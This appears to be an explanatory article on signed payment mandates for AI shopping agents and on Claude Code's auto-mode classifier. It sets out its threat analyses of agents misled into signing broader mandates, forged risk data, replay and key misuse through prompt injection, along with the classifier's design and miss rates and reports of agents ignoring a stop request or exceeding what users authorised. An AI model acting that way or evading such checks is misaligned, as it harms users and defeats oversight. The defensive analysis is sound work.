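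The agent then drafts two closed mandates, each authorising one exact transaction. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the payment mandate covers 4,500 cents to Larkfield from the card ending 3107. Both contain the signed checkout's hash, which begins 7f3a. The trusted surface shows the buyer the order and the payment, she approves them with her fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.

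Next, the agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token, a stand-in for the card number that is valid only for this purchase. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to Larkfield. Larkfield's code compares the hash in the mandate with the hash of the current order. If Larkfield had raised the price to $48 in the meantime, the hashes would differ and the purchase would stop. If the hashes match, Larkfield requests payment, and its processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same order.

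With this method, the buyer still approves each transaction, and according to AP2, an ordinary online checkout could often replace it. The signatures mainly add a record of exactly what the buyer approved, which could matter in a dispute.

In either mode, the buyer's signature can come from one of two sources. Her bank, for example, could issue a digital credential to an app on her phone, which then signs for her. A shop that trusts the bank can accept her mandates whichever agent she uses. The company that provides the agent can instead show her the mandate on its own trusted surface and sign with its own key. This needs no credential from a bank, but every shop must decide whether to trust each provider, and the signature is only the provider's assurance that she consented. AP2 forbids the provider from letting the agent use this key without the trusted surface.

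### The purchase with the buyer away

Now suppose it is Tuesday 6 October 2026 and the cameras she likes all cost more than $50. She wants the agent to buy one if the price falls before Friday. In the autonomous mode, she signs two open mandates, which set limits for a transaction whose details are not yet known. The agent repeats back what it expects to buy, then the trusted surface shows her the limits and takes her fingerprint as before. She then puts her phone away.

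On Wednesday afternoon, Larkfield cuts the price of the CAM-2041 to $45. The agent requests a signed checkout and signs the closed mandates with its own key. There are now five signed documents. The table gives the first four characters of each hash, and K7 stands for the agent's public key.

| Document | Signed for or by | Contents | Hashes of other documents it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate (c91e) | Buyer | One CAM-2041 or one CAM-2055, from Larkfield Cameras or Odell Photo; agent key K7; expires Thursday 8 October, 23:59 | None |
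| Open payment mandate (52d8) | Buyer | At most 5,000 US cents, to Larkfield or Odell, from card ending 3107; agent key K7; same expiry | c91e |
| Checkout (7f3a) | Larkfield | One CAM-2041, total $45 | None |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent, with the secret half of K7 | Authorises Larkfield's checkout | c91e, 7f3a |
| Closed payment mandate | Agent, with the secret half of K7 | 4,500 US cents to Larkfield from card ending 3107 | 52d8, 7f3a |

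A thief who copied the open mandates would also need the secret half of the agent's key, K7, to sign a closed mandate that verifiers accept.

The hashes stop anyone from combining documents that do not belong together. Both closed mandates contain 7f3a, so the payment can only go towards this order. The open payment mandate contains c91e, which ties the $50 to the search for a camera. If the buyer had also signed mandates for shoes costing up to $200, the agent could not use that $200 to buy a more expensive camera.

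The list of products is stricter than the buyer's original request. AP2 currently defines only two constraints on what an agent may order, one for the permitted merchants and one for the permitted items, which it identifies by product number. A constraint can't simply specify "a camera", so the agent must find suitable models while the buyer is still there, and she must approve the list. If she checks the list carefully, an order for a dummy security camera will fail because its product number is not on the list. An order that adds a $4 memory card will also fail, because the basket must match the listed items and quantities exactly. But the check will not catch an unsuitable camera that is on the list, such as one that takes film, so the buyer has to notice it when she approves the list on Tuesday.

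AP2 can leave the agent to interpret part of a buyer's request. In one of AP2's own examples, the buyer wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Code can enforce the price directly. To enforce the location, the agent would have to turn "close" into a list of particular tickets, and the buyer would have to agree with its choice. Anyone can define a further constraint, such as a product category, by publishing its format and a procedure for testing it. However, a shop whose software doesn't support that constraint must reject any mandate that relies on it.

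The amount of judgement the autonomous mode removes from the buyer thus depends on the mandate. If she lists one camera and one shop, she leaves open only the exact price and the moment of purchase. With no item list, the same protocol would let the agent buy anything those two shops sell for $50 or less.

AP2 also restricts what each verifier can see. The lists in the open mandates contain hashes instead of entries, and the agent reveals only the entries a verifier needs. Larkfield learns that the buyer would accept a CAM-2041 from Larkfield, but need not learn about the other model or the other shop. A shop that knew the buyer's $50 limit could price the camera at $49.99. The shop does not need to see the limit, because it is in the payment mandate, which the agent sends to the credential provider.

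### The acceptance rule

The purchase goes ahead only if every part of the following rule is true, where ∧ means "and":

accept = S ∧ K ∧ H ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ∧ E ∧ U

| Condition | In the camera purchase |
|---|---|
| S: all signatures are valid | The signatures for the buyer, Larkfield and the agent match their public keys |
| K: the open mandates name the agent's key | The key that signed the closed mandates is K7 |
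| H: the hashes match | The current order gives 7f3a, and the mandates refer to one another correctly |
| C₁ to Cₙ: the order satisfies every constraint | 4,500 is no more than 5,000; one CAM-2041 is on the list; so are Larkfield and the card |
| E: the mandates have not expired | Wednesday afternoon is before 23:59 on Thursday |
| U: the agent has not already used the mandates | No earlier order succeeded under them |

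When the buyer is present, K and the constraints drop out, because she signs the closed mandates herself.

A single false condition stops the purchase, whatever the agent writes to the shop to justify it. If a prompt injection persuades the agent to order a $400 lens, the order still fails because 40,000 cents is over the limit of 5,000. Adding a constraint can only reduce the set of orders that pass. If a verifier does not recognise a constraint, it must count that constraint as false, so a gap in its software leads to a refusal. The rule does not protect against a missing constraint. AP2 defines none for the delivery address, for instance, so an order for the right camera could pass with the wrong address.

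Each verifier tests only part of the rule. Larkfield checks the goods, the merchant and the hash of its own order. The credential provider checks the amount, the payee and the card before it releases a token. The processor then confirms that the payment and the order belong together. A card network may also run the credential provider's checks.

The last two conditions are weaker in AP2 than the others. The protocol recommends an expiry time just long enough for the task, but the field is optional. To prevent double use, AP2 prohibits the shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again unless a verifier has rejected the previous attempt. It also suggests having ordinary code in the agent's software control the agent's key and check each closed mandate before signing. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject a second use, but AP2 does not require them to. If a compromised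 agent orders one camera from Larkfield and another from Odell, each shop sees valid mandates and cannot see the other's order. Only a party on the payment side that keeps a record could stop the second purchase. Enforcing a total budget across repeated purchases requires the same kind of record.

### Receipts and refusals

After checking a mandate, the verifier returns a signed receipt containing the result and the hash of the closed mandate. Larkfield's receipt might contain the result "success" and order number L-88213, and the processor's would identify the payment. The agent stores each receipt with the mandates and reduces what the open mandate still permits, often to nothing.

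A refusal does not always end the purchase. Suppose the buyer's mandate contained a new constraint, "no refurbished goods", that Larkfield's software could not test. Larkfield would return an error called "unresolved constraint", and the agent could ask the buyer to approve the finished order herself. A merchant may also require the buyer's approval when it is unsure it can meet her request. An invalid signature, however, ends the attempt.

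Step-up approval means asking a person to approve a transaction only when it meets a stated trigger. In AP2, one trigger is that the machine cannot finish its own check. This divides the work sensibly, since the buyer is asked about orders the code could not check rather than about every order.

### What other designs prove

AP2's mandates show that an order falls within limits that someone signed for the buyer. Other designs establish different facts about a transaction, and several could work alongside AP2.

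Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is meant to give other parties proof of what the buyer authorised, even if they don't use AP2. Kaushik calls AP2 the coordination layer and Verifiable Intent the evidence layer. The Verifiable Intent record links the buyer to a key, often one on her device, and states the limits she set. The merchant, the card network and the bank that issued the card can each verify the part they need without relying on the agent provider's logs. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*, a merchant can also use the record to decide whether to ask the buyer for confirmation.

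The two designs overlap, since AP2's mandates are also signed records that several parties can check. Verifiable Intent would most clearly benefit card issuers. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely share information about what a consumer asked an agent to do. American Express's Intent Intelligence, described in ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), has a similar aim. The customer approves instructions such as a merchant and a maximum budget, and American Express's system generates an identifier and a token from them. The agent needs that token to obtain a payment credential, so the issuer can see the instructions before the purchase rather than after a complaint.

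A shop may also want to know which agent is contacting it. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online analysis of AP2, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on authenticating agents from server to server. That could help a shop tell a known company's shopping agent from an impostor, but it would not show whether the buyer had asked for a camera. AP2 is instead designed to constrain agents that nobody has reason to trust, and it leaves their identification to the wider commerce system.

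#### Keys that nobody can copy

Anyone who steals an agent's secret key can sign as the agent. Many agents are even easier to impersonate because they use fixed passwords or tokens stored as plain data. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on such credentials. In a 2025 attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using the AI tools installed there to search for them.

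Ganesan's proposed Agent Authenticator is a separate program that keeps the agent's keys in a security chip and signs requests for it. The agent's model never receives a key. The software that launched the agent, not the model, supplies the website's address, so a model that has followed a link to a fake shop cannot obtain a signature that the real shop would accept. Each signature includes a counter that must rise every time. If a service receives a signature whose counter has not risen, it treats the key as copied and revokes it.

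A person signs the agent's mandate with a passkey, which many people already use to log in with a fingerprint or face scan. The mandate can list actions that the person must also approve individually, called step-up approval. For each of these, the authenticator sends a summary of the action to her phone, and her approval covers the hash of that action, so the agent cannot reuse it for another. If the mandate allows, an agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, which can receive no more authority than the first one had. AP2 does not yet specify how to pass mandates between agents.

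The chip stops an attacker from copying the key, but Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore still use the key by getting the authenticator to sign.

#### Limits that hold the money

In AP2, a spending limit has effect only if the verifiers run their checks. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a design called TIVA, in which a smart contract both holds the money the agent spends and enforces the limit. A smart contract is a program that the computers of a blockchain all run in the same way. In TIVA, the contract releases money only when the agent's signature is valid and the payment fits the user's mandate or standing rules. One example allows $10 a day in digital tokens for cloud services and requires the user's approval for anything more.

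The contract suits an agent that buys data at three cents a query better than one that buys a camera. It can compare amounts, dates and payees and keep a running total without relying on the agent, but it cannot inspect a delivered camera. Even a category such as "cloud services" has to be translated into something the contract can test, such as a list of approved payees, which someone has to keep up to date.

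A smart contract's data are usually public, so Acharya adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The camera buyer's agent could prove that it holds a mandate signed by her and that the price is within her limit, without disclosing the limit. In AP2, by contrast, the credential provider has to see her limit of 5,000 cents to compare it with the price. The proof improves her privacy but doesn't make the check any stricter, because ordinary code would also test whether the price is within the limit.

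Hardware attestation gives evidence of which program an agent is running. Some processors have an isolated area where an agent can run, and the processor signs a statement that identifies the code there. A smart contract could refuse payments unless that code matched a version the user had approved. Acharya describes agents on the NEAR blockchain that run in several such areas, all of which must sign a transaction, so the other copies would still block an attacker who altered one. But attestation shows only that the program is the approved one, and an unaltered agent can still follow instructions it reads on a malicious web page.

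Acharya claims that under TIVA, an agent cannot make a payment that the user did not intend or permit, but concedes that an agent could act in undesirable ways within its permitted scope. The concession describes all these designs more accurately. They can prevent payments outside limits that a program can test, but "intent" in their names and descriptions means the limits a user signed, not everything she wanted.

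### How far the designs have got

Most of these designs are new, and some exist only on paper.

| Design | What a passed check shows | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 v0.2 | An order falls within signed limits | Pre-release specification with sample code |
| Verifiable Intent | What the buyer authorised | Published specification with an initial implementation |
| Intent Intelligence | A purchase matches instructions the cardholder approved | Framework published in October 2026, no live integrations |
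| Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent is making a request | Launched in October 2025 |
| Agent Authenticator | An agent's key is in secure hardware and a person signed its mandate | Design, not fully built |
| TIVA | A payment satisfies a smart contract's rules | Design with a qualitative security analysis |

AP2 had no autonomous mode until version 0.2, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. AP2's sample programs use mock payment companies, so developers can follow a purchase from start to finish without moving money. The programs show that the messages fit together, but give little evidence of how the checks perform with real shops and attackers.

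The FIDO Alliance now has both AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in April that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would review and develop them. A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how agents authenticate themselves. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments.

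*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports an effort to connect several protocols. This will require agreement on what each field means as well as on its format, because if two verifiers interpret a constraint differently, one can approve an order that the other rejects.

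AP2's own documentation has this problem. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. If a credential provider's software read the 5,000 in the camera buyer's mandate as dollars, it would let the agent spend a hundred times what she had allowed.

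## What a passed check proves and what it assumes

Larkfield's software has accepted the agent's order for the $45 camera. Someone who learns this might take it to support any of four claims:

1. The transaction is authentic. The holders of the right keys signed the documents, and nobody has changed them since.
2. The transaction lies within the mandate.
3. The mandate matches what the buyer meant.
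4. The transaction serves the buyer.

A passed check supports only the claims that the transaction is authentic and within the mandate. The acceptance rule tests authenticity with its conditions on signatures, keys and hashes. It uses the constraints, the expiry time and the record of earlier use to test whether the order is within the mandate. No condition tests what the buyer meant or whether the purchase is good for her.

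Better code could not fill this gap, because the code can only compare documents. Suppose two buyers sign mandates with the same contents, each allowing the purchase of one CAM-2055, a film camera. The first buyer collects film cameras, but the second thinks the CAM-2055 is digital. Their agents place identical orders, so the code must accept both or reject both, even though the mandate matches only the first buyer's intent. A "digital only" constraint would protect the second buyer, but she or her agent would have to think of adding it.

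A mandate can also match what the buyer meant and still lead to a purchase that does not serve her. She may ask for a CAM-2041, get one, and find it too heavy to carry. The check would also stop an order $2 over her limit, even if she would much prefer that camera. A passed check does not prove that Larkfield will send a camera at all.

One aim of AP2 is to let a merchant know that an agent's request reflects "the user's true intent". According to AP2's specification, constraints let a verifier confirm that an order matches this intent, but this is true only if the mandate already matches what the user intended.

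For signatures and fixed rules, premise 3 holds for some of the five jobs but not others. A passed check can confirm who is asking at least as well as a button press can. It can show that consent the buyer gave on Tuesday covers an order on Wednesday, and it leaves a record for anyone who later has to decide who is responsible. But it can compare the purchase with the buyer's wishes, or catch a mistake, only as far as the mandate expresses those wishes. Even the jobs it does well depend on assumptions about people and companies that the code cannot test.

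### A $50 limit that became $80

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) identifies 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 that remain even if nobody can forge a signature and all software follows AP2's rules for building and linking mandates. The paper sorts these threats by what each one corrupts.

| What the threat corrupts | Threats | Rated High |
|---|---|---|
| The information from which an agent or buyer forms a mandate | 10 | 2 |
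| The link between a signature and the party responsible for it | 9 | 1 |
| The software, directories and tools that a party relies on | 13 | 3 |
| The link between what the user authorised and what happens | 9 | 1 |
| The records needed to settle a dispute | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 48 | 8 |

No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the researchers built their own test system and demonstrated all eight High threats on it. In one demonstration, a user makes a request like the camera buyer's, asking for one camera at no more than $50 and leaving the agent to buy it. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need authority for up to $80 and that the payee will be decided at checkout. The agent drafts an open payment mandate with a maximum of $80 and no list of permitted payees. A second AI agent, meant to compare the draft with the user's request, raises no objection because a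 software update has loosened its instructions. The user signs the mandate, and the merchant charges $80 for the camera.

Every check after the signature correctly passes, because the transaction amount of 8,000 does not exceed the mandate's limit of 8,000. The transaction is authentic and within the mandate, but the mandate does not match what the user meant. Her $50 limit appears only in her conversation with the agent, and no verifier reads that conversation.

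Aviv and colleagues suggest that the trusted surface should display the exact maximum, flag a missing payee limit and refuse to sign for more than the user's own limit. The refusal would work only if the trusted surface got her limit from somewhere other than the agent. If she typed in 50 herself, ordinary code could compare it with 80, but a misled agent could supply 80 as her limit.

Automatic testing may not find this weakness before a system goes into use. The researchers built a scanner that inspects an AP2 system's code and probes a test copy of it. In every run on a design with several cooperating agents, like the one in the camera case, the scanner missed the threat of misleading information before signing, though it found that threat in two other designs.

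The High ratings are also a poor guide to how much money is at risk. Each score is the average of two ratings out of 10, reduced by 3% because the evidence comes from demonstrations rather than real attacks. One rating measures severity as for ordinary software, and the other adds up ten features of AI agents, such as autonomy and unpredictability. A score of 7.0 or more counts as High. Misleading an agent before signing has an ordinary severity of 8.3 and a final score of 7.2. Replay, which means reusing an authorisation that has already served its purpose, has a higher ordinary severity of 8.9. But it counts as Medium, with a score of 6.3, or 6.7 where several agents can act at once, because it depends less on the agent being an AI.

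Eight outside raters who applied the same method reached the same band in 111 of 120 ratings. Their agreement shows that others can repeat the scoring, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks would happen or succeed. The scores also assume that a company has taken no precautions.

### The buyer understood what she signed

In the $80 case, the trusted surface showed that the ceiling was higher and the payee limit was missing, but it described these changes as headroom for the checkout. The user could have refused to sign, and the protocol depended on her doing so.

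Signing a mandate is therefore a human approval too, and people can misjudge it like any other. A mandate might get more attention than an agent's fortieth request of the day, because the buyer signs it once, at a time she chooses. But an error in it can cost more. AP2 lets a payment mandate recur, for example monthly for up to 12 payments. If a buyer overlooked a $30 increase in such a mandate's per-payment ceiling, she could lose $360, while someone who approved each payment would have 12 chances to notice.

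Reading the screen carefully does not protect a user if she signs something different from what it shows. Aviv and colleagues include threats in which the summary on the trusted surface differs from the signed fields, or in which an attacker has taken over the surface. AP2 bans AI models from serving as the trusted surface, which removes one cause of a mismatch, but ordinary software can also have bugs, and its operator can be dishonest.

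### The constraints capture her intention

A buyer can understand every line of a mandate and still fail to notice what is missing from it. One threat on the list is an agent that fills in missing limits itself instead of asking the user, which produces a broader mandate than she wanted. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes a related problem in which an agent may reason correctly about what its user wants but then write the wrong instruction, for instance because it converted a unit incorrectly.

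Even if the cryptography is flawless, nobody can steal a key, every verifier runs every check, and no message gets lost, the checks can still approve the wrong purchase. Suppose the buyer wants a CAM-2041, but the agent puts CAM-2014, a dummy security camera, on her list and she does not notice the swapped digits. When the agent orders the dummy on Wednesday, every check passes. If the agent instead orders the CAM-2041 she wanted, Larkfield has to refuse because that number is not on her list.

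Better cryptography would not help this buyer. It would ensure that the dummy was the only camera her agent could buy, and it would leave strong evidence that she had asked for it. It is fair to defend signatures by saying they were only meant to tie a person to a document, but anyone who does so can no longer claim that a passed check shows what the buyer wanted.

### The keys are in the right hands

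If someone other than the owner has a signing key, a valid signature no longer proves that the transaction is authentic. A verifier cannot detect this from the signature, because a thief's signature passes the same check as the owner's. How much the thief can do depends on whose key it is.

| Stolen key | What the thief can sign | What still limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Closed mandates | The open mandates that name this key |
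| Buyer's | Any mandate in her name | Checks outside AP2, such as the bank's fraud controls |
| Agent provider's | Mandates for any customer whose consent it vouches for | The same outside checks |
| Merchant's | Checkouts and receipts | The buyer's mandates, which the order must still satisfy |
| Credential provider's or processor's | Payment tokens or receipts | Checks by the card network and the bank |

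The agent's key is the one most exposed to an AI model, and AP2 sensibly gives it the least power. A thief with this key and the camera buyer's open mandates can buy only a listed camera from a listed shop for at most $50, though perhaps more than once. Theft of the agent provider's key is more worrying because it could expose every customer who has no digital credential from their bank and so relies on the provider to confirm their consent.

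A thief may not need a copy of the key. Mao and colleagues point out that ordinary key management relies on a human owner who can recognise a trick, whereas a prompt injection may get a model to reveal a credential or misuse it. Secure hardware and a requirement for several signatures both reduce the exposure, but they add a delay that could matter for an agent trading in fast markets, though it matters little for a camera.

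### Each verifier does its own checking

Because each party in AP2 sees only the information it needs, one party often cannot tell when another has skipped a check. If the credential provider failed to compare the price with the $50 limit, Larkfield, which does not see the limit, would accept an order for the listed camera at $400. The card network and the payment processor may also verify the payment mandate, and either could stop the order if it compared the price with the limit.

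A small shop that hires a contractor to run its checks may well get better checking than it could do itself. But if the shop and the credential provider hire the same contractor, one fault in its software could defeat both checks.

A verifier can also run its checks on information that it has no reason to trust. According to AP2's documentation, a payment mandate may include risk data, signals of possible fraud that the trusted surface collects. Aviv and colleagues found that in AP2's reference implementation, these data are written by the shopping agent, which the verifiers are supposed to be checking, and no verifier checks where the data came from. In their demonstration, someone with a stolen card number reports that the risk is low and that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. The credential provider then releases the means of payment, and the processor skips the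 step that only the real cardholder could have completed.

In another demonstration, a payments platform runs one credential provider for many merchants. Its store of approvals does not record which merchant each approval belongs to, so a small merchant can obtain payment tokens for a rival's customer. The platform's log shows only that the platform issued a token, so an investigator relying on that log could not tell which merchant had requested it.

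### The verifiers know whether a mandate has been used

A valid mandate looks the same the second time someone presents it. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay studied this problem in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, published in February 2026. They examined the earlier version of AP2; version 0.2 came out two months later. They were as concerned about honest software as about thieves, because agents routinely retry failed requests and run several tasks at once.

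The researchers simulated two kinds of misuse. In replay, an agent or attacker submits the same mandate again for the same purpose. In redirection, a failure of context binding, someone uses a mandate meant for one merchant or task with another. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times, which is how the researchers interpreted AP2's requirements at the time, stopped neither. Adding a record of used mandates stopped only replay, and adding a test that the mandate belonged to the agent, merchant and task in the request stopped only redirection. With both safeguards, the verifier stopped every simulated attack and rejected no legitimate requests.

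The results of 0% and 100% were predictable, since a program without a record of past mandates cannot detect a repeat. The more useful finding is that neither safeguard can replace the other. Checks using both were also fast, averaging about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

The evidence on storage is weaker. Lan and colleagues report that the record needed only about 12 megabytes, but their test lasted ten seconds. Their design deletes each entry after a minute and rejects mandates older than that. The camera buyer's mandates last more than two days, and at the same rate, two days of entries would take up roughly 200 gigabytes. A large payment company could easily store that much, but the test is a poor guide to the storage needed for mandates that have to wait for a price to fall.

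Version 0.2 answers most of these findings, though not all.

| Misuse | What version 0.2 provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a payment to another merchant or order | The closed payment mandate names the payee and contains the hash of one signed checkout | Little, if verifiers compare them |
| Submitting one closed mandate twice | The mandate fits only one checkout, and AP2's examples include a one-time number | Someone must keep a record of past use |
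| Making several closed mandates from one open mandate | The agent must receive a rejection before it tries again | Verifiers need not enforce the rule |

The rule against presenting an open mandate twice is addressed to the shopping agent. But AP2's specification also states that, when an AI model handles a role's communication, "the Agent itself is a potential attacker", and an attacker has no reason to obey the rule. The rule still helps prevent accidents, such as an honest agent ordering again because a reply is slow. However, a shop cannot tell whether the agent's provider enforces it with ordinary code.

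A record of closed mandates would not solve this either, because an agent that orders from both Larkfield and Odell signs two closed mandates, and each is new. The record has to show that both came from the same open payment mandate, 52d8. The buyer's credential provider could keep such a record, because every payment from her card passes through it. If she had let the agent choose among cards from three banks, each bank might see only the payments made with its own card.

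AP2's limits on the total budget and the number of repeat payments also need such a record. According to its vendor's documentation, FARIGATE, a small vendor's system for checking mandates, writes these two limits into its evidence file but does not yet enforce them across payments, though it is planned. A buyer who set a $200 budget might reasonably expect such a check to keep her agent within it.

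The new protections also work only when both sides use them. In one demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, an agent falls back to the older version of AP2 without its user or the merchant noticing, and loses the protections against replay and redirection. A record of use also cannot help with the $80 camera. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier cannot stop a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate for a purpose its user never intended.

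### A withdrawal arrives in time

On Wednesday morning the buyer's brother gives her a camera, and she tells her agent to stop looking. Her message may have no effect, as Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw had none, and the mandates remain valid until 23:59 on Thursday. If the agent places the order on Wednesday afternoon, the order is authentic and within the mandate, and the mandate matches what she meant on Tuesday, even though she no longer consents to the purchase.

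AP2's specification recommends a short expiry time for mandates but does not describe a message a buyer can send to cancel one sooner. The eight security requirements that Aviv and colleagues list for AP2 cover expired and reused mandates but not withdrawn ones.

A short expiry time is a clumsy substitute for withdrawal. If each mandate lasted an hour, an unwanted one could do harm for an hour at most. But a buyer waiting from Tuesday noon to the end of Thursday for a price to fall would have to sign 60 mandates, which brings back the interruptions that the mandate was supposed to remove.

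The credential provider is probably the best place to cancel, because the agent cannot pay by card without a token from it. If the buyer tells her bank to refuse the mandate, the purchase stops even if the agent ignores her. The bank must then check every payment against its list of cancellations, because the signature on a cancelled mandate remains valid. If she cancels just after the bank issues the token, she may have to ask Larkfield for a refund.

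### Narrower mandates

The obvious response to the $80 camera and the swapped digits is for people to sign narrower mandates. Mao and colleagues recommend tying an agent's permissions to one narrow task rather than giving it standing access to an account, but they recognise that overly tight limits interfere with legitimate transactions.

Suppose forty cameras will fall below $50 this week, and the buyer would be happy with thirty of them. A mandate for any camera under $50 allows thirty good purchases and ten bad ones. A list of two well-chosen models allows no bad purchases, but it rules out at least twenty-eight good ones, and she gets nothing if neither model falls below $50. To write the list, she has to compare cameras herself, which is part of the work she wanted the agent to do.

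If she also fixes the seller, the price and the hour, the mandate permits one transaction, which she has approved in advance. She need not be awake when the price falls, but she has still made every decision that an approval on Wednesday would have required. The machine only checks that the agent has carried out those decisions. Such a mandate does not show that machines can replace human approval, because she still gave her approval a day earlier.

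The reply is stronger for limits that a buyer can set without knowing what the agent will find, such as a maximum amount, a single use and an early expiry time. Each takes her a few seconds to set. These limits cap what a bad purchase can cost her, though they don't make a good purchase more likely.

A narrow mandate can also save a lot of work when purchases repeat. Someone who orders the same contact lenses every month can name the product, seller and price once, making one careful decision instead of twelve. A developer whose agent buys data at three cents a query can name the data service and set a budget of $30, which covers 1,000 queries. At the $20 an hour used earlier, spending two minutes writing the mandate would cost about 67 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per query. The mandate doesn't ensure that each query is worth making, but a wasted query costs only three cents.

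People may not want to make even these decisions in advance. Most of the rules that participants wrote in Yan's study only put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. But the study simulated a day with an unfamiliar assistant, and someone who had bought the same lenses for years might be more willing to decide in advance.

The trade-off is worst for a one-time purchase that the buyer cannot yet describe. If she asks for "a present for my brother, up to $50", fixed rules can enforce the price limit and perhaps the shop. They can enforce the choice of present only if she makes that choice herself. Otherwise she must accept whatever the agent picks, or have a person or a machine judge whether it is suitable.

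## AI models as approvers

A model approver, unlike fixed rules, can judge whether a purchase suits a request such as "a present for my brother, up to $50". If the agent picked a dummy security camera, the model might reject it as an odd gift. It could also consider an earlier remark that the brother already owns a film camera.

Coding agents raise the same problem. Uploading code to a company's private storage is routine, but uploading the same code to a public site is a leak. A rule against all uploads would stop the agent from doing routine work, and users often state where code may go only in ordinary language, if at all.

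A model approver mainly does two of the five jobs of an approval, comparing the transaction with what the principal wants and catching errors and attacks. It can check whether the consent she has already given covers the transaction, but it cannot consent for her.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

Most of the evidence concerns auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview and a safer alternative to switching off every check. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would also start in auto mode a week later on Pro, Max and Team plans.

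When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code first applies the user's fixed rules, which can forbid the action or require Claude Code to ask the user first. Auto mode then allows actions that only read files. It also allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can normally undo with version control. Most other actions go to the classifier, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) that allows or blocks them.

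The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block the action when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic gives it a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, some exceptions, and rules for determining what the user has authorised. Under these rules, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

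The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact actions the agent proposes. Software strips out the agent's explanations and everything the agent has read, such as web pages, files and the output of earlier commands. This prevents the agent from using its explanations to persuade the classifier and keeps malicious instructions in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. A separate check scans what the agent is about to read and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection.

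According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier by default blocks releases to live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. A specific enough request from the user can lift many of these blocks. Anthropic has also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, which includes sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command herself. These refusals still depend on a model recognising the action, whereas a rule in ordinary code stops every action that matches it.

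When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In an automated job with no user to ask, the program stops.

### Anthropic's own error rates

For the March launch, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and auto mode blocked 0.4% of the safe ones. On a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The set included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so it left out any overreach that nobody noticed.

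The classifier's quick first decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of the safe actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding a second review cut the mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% can produce more mistaken blocks than correct ones. If one action in a thousand is overreaching, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 overreaching ones and about 40 safe ones, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. This high share of mistakes is a good reason to send a refusal back to the agent and not straight to the user.

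In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Fixed rules cannot judge whether a user has agreed to an action, and the classifier often judged it wrongly in these cases. Anthropic tried to correct the errors by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

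The later figures come from different kinds of test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, misses fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% probably understates auto mode's miss rate somewhat, because it includes the attacks Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier.

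Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Besides lacking random assignment, the comparison gives percentages of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions, so the mode with the lower percentage could still have more harmful sessions. For example, if each mode had 100,000 sessions, and Anthropic flagged 1,000 in auto mode and 300 with manual approval, auto mode would have 24 harmful sessions and manual approval about 19. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

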